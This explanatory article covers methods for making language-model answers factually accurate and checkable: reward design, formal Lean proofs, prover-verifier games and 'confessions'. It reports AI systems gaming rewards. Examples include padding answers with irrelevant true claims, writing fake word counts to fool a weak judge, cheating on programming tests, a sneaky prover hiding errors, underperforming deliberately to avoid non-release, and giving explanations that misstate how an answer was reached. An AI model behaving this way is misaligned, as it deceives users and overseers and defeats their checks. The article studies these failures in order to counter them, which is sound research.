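The simplest way to train on a checker's results is to have a model write several answers to the same question, score them, and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The model is then trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer using direct preference optimisation, the method behind PretrainRL's preference loss. Tian and colleagues (2023) and FLAME (2024) trained models on such pairs, using automatic measures of accuracy to rank the answers.

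Chen, Kulikov and colleagues later measured how this affects the answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, scored them with VeriScore and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points, and the answers could differ in length by at most about 10 percent. Without the length limit, the answer with higher precision would usually be the shorter one, and the model could learn to write less instead of writing more accurately.

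Before training on these pairs, they fine-tuned the model on a separate set of questions, using the most precise of ten answers to each. This made its answers more precise but less detailed. Training on the pairs then restored the detail and raised precision further, to 67.8 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the original model. However, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 38 percent of the time. Measuring only the number and precision of the claims would have missed this loss of quality.

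### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Preference pairs come from answers that the model wrote before training, so they do not include the mistakes it makes later. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and the checker scores them immediately, so the checker must be fast. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running its searches and judgements in parallel.

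Reinforcement learning on maths and code does not seem to make long answers more accurate. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 factual questions with a different reward:

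reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail, with each further fact adding less than the one before. *B*, which is meant to keep the answers relevant and helpful, is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

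The first term is 16/21, or 0.76, for the answer with 16 supported claims out of 20, and 5/6, or 0.83, for the answer with five out of five. The short answer therefore scores higher on precision alone. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the long answer scores higher, with a total of 1.05 against 1.01. With λ at 0.01, the short answer still scores higher. With μ at 0.1 and no reward for detail, the long answer scores 0.86 and the short one 0.83 if the judge prefers the long answer to the reference answer but does not prefer the short one to it.

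The table shows averages over the six question sets. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
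| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Answers from the model rewarded for precision and detail had the best factual scores but were the least popular. The model had learned to add true but largely irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A claim checker cannot detect this padding because every added claim is true.

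Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that a reward for precision makes answers shorter. But in these results the number of supported claims rose even when precision was the only reward, so irrelevance was the more serious problem. Their main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance but no separate reward for detail. It still gave 23 percent more supported claims per answer than the original model, though about a third of its claims remained unsupported.

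The relevance term could teach the model to write answers that one particular judge rates highly. The judge in training was Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-4o made the final comparisons, so the improvement isn't specific to the training judge. The evidence on accuracy is less independent, because the final test also used VeriScore with Google Search, though with different language models. A model that had learned to make claims that are easy to find on Google would score well in both training and testing. No people checked the answers, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute to the cost. Their main tests also don't cover skills such as maths and coding.

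*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It measures recall with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and precision with a reward model trained to recognise true claims. The checklist is based on verified facts that the base model has expressed, so training encourages the model to include facts it can already produce. This is a better standard for a complete answer than a fixed *K*. The weak point is probably the reward model, which scores claims without looking up evidence and may accept errors that it shares with the model being trained.

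### Paying only for answers without contradictions

A continuous score gives a model many small ways to improve its reward without becoming more accurate. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore use a "binary retrieval-augmented reward", which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took training prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt before training. Software then selected the most relevant passages from these pages, and the open model Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with them at once. Because this method didn't split answers into claims, training was two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

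A binary reward should be harder to game because reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. Suppose adding safe but irrelevant facts to an answer raises a continuous score by 0.02. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.001, training carried to its optimum multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the unpadded one by e^(0.02/0.001), or almost 500 million. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves in that direction. Under the binary reward, both answers score 1 if neither contains a contradiction, so their relative odds stay the same.

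Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two small reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers to general requests. The last column averages scores on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
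|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The VeriScore reward reduced unsupported claims almost as much as the binary reward, but it made general answers much worse. The reward for general quality, a 0-to-10 rating from a language model, made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

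The comparison is less fair to VeriScore than it looks, because this version of the reward does not appear to include a relevance term. In the Meta experiment, adding that term raised the share of answers preferred to the original from 43.5 to 54.4 percent. A direct comparison of the binary reward with the combined one would be more informative.

The binary reward made biographies much shorter, mostly by removing errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. For Qwen3-4B, the share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 66.2 to 37.7 percent, and the average score on the ten tests fell by half a point. The reward also made both models abstain more often on short questions, because "I don't know" makes no claim that could be contradicted.

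This incentive can make answers too short. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77 percent of the time, but one with 20 claims only 36 percent of the time. A model that cannot tell which of its claims are wrong can therefore get a higher reward by writing less. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this in one test with β at 0.001, where the model gave brief, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented it. They still used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter model, so a suitable value has to be found for each model.

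A model could also exploit gaps in the evidence. An invented birthday for an obscure person earns the full reward if no saved page gives the real date. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale, because the final test counted unsupported claims as errors and their number fell sharply. But the test checked biographies and similar descriptions of known subjects, for which documents are easy to find. A model might behave differently on subjects that few pages cover.

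Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a model's score on any of ten general tests fell by more than 10 percent. Other developers could copy this sensible precaution, but it limits the evidence that other skills survived. Because the test scores helped determine which version of the model they reported, skills outside those tests may have suffered more.

### What OpenAI reports about its own models

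Developers publish claim-level results for commercial models, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning had a 65 percent smaller share of claims with errors than its predecessor o3, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and with web browsing enabled. Its share of answers with at least one major error was 78 percent smaller. These figures come from the grader that agreed with people on 75 percent of claims.

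OpenAI also tested the models on public sets of prompts that ask for biographies or detailed explanations. It used o3 to list the claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten. GPT-5 with reasoning made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse while answering. The result is more convincing because o3 graded both models' answers, so any tendency to accept its own mistakes would have favoured o3.

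The most recent figures are for ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), an announcement from May, reports that the model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes prompts" in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.3 Instant is the direct predecessor, since there was no GPT-5.4 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

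The announcement gives no absolute error rates. A reduction of 52.5 percent could mean that errors fell from 10 to 4.75 per hundred claims or from 2 to 0.95, a difference that matters to someone asking about a drug. The announcement also doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from shorter answers. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter and more to the point. If the reported figure counts false claims per answer and the new answers contained a fifth fewer claims, the share of claims that are false would have fallen by only about 41 percent.

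The result for flagged conversations is also hard to interpret because a model had already failed on them. If the failures came from GPT-5.3 Instant and OpenAI compared the new answers with the original ones, some improvement would be likely even without a better model, since an answer that was wrong partly by chance may be right on a second attempt. Running both models again on the same prompts and publishing their error rates would remove this doubt.

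## Formal proofs, checkable solutions and reports on a model's own answer

Claim checkers usually use a language model as the judge, so a reader has to trust one model's assessment of another model's answer. Developers can reduce this dependence by having the model write a proof that a simple program can check, a solution that a person or a small model can follow, or a separate report on where its answer fell short.

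### Proofs that a program can check

In a proof language such as Lean, a model writes both a mathematical statement and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results. Here is a short example:

```
theorem larger_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ m : Nat, n < m ∧ m % 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨2 * n + 2, by omega, by omega⟩
```

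The first two lines state that for every natural number *n* there is a number *m* that is larger than *n* and even. The last line proves this by proposing 2*n* + 2 and calling omega, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, once for each condition. If the model had proposed 2*n* + 1, the second call would have failed because that number is odd. The kernel also checks the detailed proof that omega builds, so a bug in omega cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. An early OpenAI system wrote such proofs for school competition problems.

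The kernel's acceptance of a proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what the author says it means. Without "n < m", the theorem named "larger_even" would be only that an even number exists, and the kernel would accept 0 as proof despite the name. Definitions can also mislead readers. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a statement about differences may not mean what a reader expects.

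The same gap exists in ordinary arithmetic. In Full Fact's test, Gemini gave a wrong figure for small-boat arrivals because it started from the wrong total. Lean would still accept the subtraction, which was correct.

The kernel is much harder to exploit as a training reward than a claim checker, because padding and confident wording cannot get a false step accepted. But if the model also writes the formal statement, it can earn the reward by proving something easier than the developers intended.

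### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model, all with Lean proofs. The document has 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel can verify the results by reading only the formal statements and the definitions they use. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and proofs.

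OpenAI was more cautious about a much larger release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

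OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. A faithful Lean version would have exposed such a mistake, because the kernel would have rejected the step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

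The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total. This is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because few people can have read more than a small part of the collection so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the failed attempts, mathematicians could see how often the model produces a convincing argument for something it has not proved.

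Lean does not help decide which results deserve attention. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A Lean proof also doesn't make the accompanying paper readable or, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, establish that a result is new.

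In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper together with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper, so they may not contain the same proof. In one lemma, for example, the estimate stated in the paper is stronger than the one proved in the code.

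This probably does not invalidate the result. If the final theorem in the code correctly states the Navier–Stokes problem, the kernel has verified it, regardless of the paper's intermediate claims. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, believes that the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the formal check does not guarantee the written proof, which is the one mathematicians have been trying to understand.

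Another result has no published proof for outsiders to check. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Most answers have no formal version, and few readers know Lean. People can also check solutions written in ordinary language, but training a model only to get the right answer can make this harder. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. As reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, it began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, and its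 text eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, and OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover has two roles, which depend on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it should write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts. Each round of training has two stages:

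1. The software trains a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. It then trains a fresh prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores. The new solutions go into the next verifier's training data.

Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is:

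reward = *V′* or −*V′* if *V′* > 0, and −1 otherwise

The sign is positive if the helpful prover's solution is correct or the sneaky prover's solution is wrong. The table applies the formula to three invented scores.

| Solution | *V′* | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct but confusing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

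The helpful prover therefore gets no reward for a correct answer unless the verifier finds the solution more convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the prover's two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

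With the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier in later rounds. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

The effect carried over to people, who became faster and more accurate over the rounds at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, but no easier, and more of them were correct.

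The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The training also produces a model that is good at hiding errors when prompted to do so. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

These results are from 2024 and cover one set of easy problems with known answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. Developers first train a solver only for correct answers. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution so that a weaker model can check it, while keeping the answer the same. The paper reports that solutions became more legible without any loss of accuracy,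 but it describes the improvement only qualitatively and leaves tests with people to future work.

### A second output rewarded for honesty

Some faults, such as an ignored instruction or a guessed figure, are hard to find even in a clear answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to report such faults. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

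The answer and the confession should be rewarded separately so that a model loses nothing by admitting a fault. Suppose a model earns one point for an answer that cheats on a test and another for honestly confessing. With separate rewards, it gets both points. If confessing cancelled the point for the answer, it would get only one. The model could then expect more points from denying that it cheated, because it would keep the point for the answer and might also earn the second by fooling the judge of the confession.

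The judge of the confession can make mistakes too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly can still earn a model the most reward. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10 percent chance of passing the tests properly and a 50 percent chance of cheating successfully, so cheating earns more reward on average. Even if the judge also accepts a false denial half the time, an honest confession earns more than a denial as long as the judge confirms it more than half the time. The judge should be able to do this easily, because the model can point to the place where it cheated.

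OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking and a judge that was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its actual length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of the model's failures. The confession for the letter stated that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

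In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing 4.4 percent of the time on average. This seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported would be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have left 22 percent of those cases unreported.

Most of the missed cases happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. This severely limits how much confessions can improve factual accuracy. A model may report that it guessed a birthday, but it is unlikely to report that a drug dose is outdated if it learned that dose from hundreds of web pages.

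Training seemed to make the model confess less fully in one test, where it had a reason to fail on purpose because a score above 50 percent would supposedly prevent its release. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept because it used relatively little computation and data. Confessions also don't prevent the behaviour they report, because a model that cheats keeps its reward for the answer.

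### Whether displayed reasoning explains the answer

Many models show some of the reasoning they write before answering, but this text may neither justify the answer nor describe how the model reached it, even if a reader assumes it does. Developers usually reward the final answer, so the intermediate text only has to help the model reach that answer. The unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment led to correct answers but did not show a reader why those answers were correct.

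Stronger evidence comes from comparing a model's text with its internal activations. Anthropic's 2025 research examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people. In another test, the researchers gave a Claude model a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, and it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to it.

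These are individual cases from older models, so they do not show how often displayed reasoning is misleading today. Confessions are also explanations given after the fact, so even an honest model's confession can be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

A model's reasoning can also reveal problems that its answer hides. In the letter example, the model wrote in its reasoning that its word counts might not be exact, but presented them as exact in the letter. Barak and colleagues compared how well another model could detect certain influences on an answer, such as a hint, by reading the reasoning or the confession. Confessions helped in some tests, but in many the reasoning was more useful. The researchers point out that a confession covers only what developers thought to ask about, while reasoning can reveal problems nobody anticipated.

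Often a reader does not need to know how the model reached its answer. A displayed calculation supports the result if every step is correct, even if the model arrived at the result another way. Vague steps give little reason to believe the answer, even if the model wrote them before answering.

### What a checker has to trust

| Output | What a checker must trust | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
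| Formal proof | The kernel, the axioms, and their own reading of the statement and definitions | Mathematics, and programs with a precise specification |
| Solution written to be checked | Their own ability, or a small verifier's, to notice a faulty step | Problems with a step-by-step solution |
| Confession | The model's report on itself | Broken instructions, shortcuts and guesses that the model recognises |

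Formal proof requires the least trust but applies to the fewest claims. Confessions can be used with almost any kind of answer, but they are the weakest evidence that an answer is right, because a model that finds no fault may have missed one. They are more useful when they report a fault, since the reader then knows what to check.

The methods can also check different parts of the same answer. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model for a child's dose, which depends on body weight. Lean can verify the multiplication, and a clear solution shows which weight and which dose per kilogram the model used. A confession may reveal that the model guessed the dose per kilogram. If the model instead learned an outdated figure, all three checks can pass even though the dose is wrong, so the pharmacist still has to compare the figure with a current guideline.
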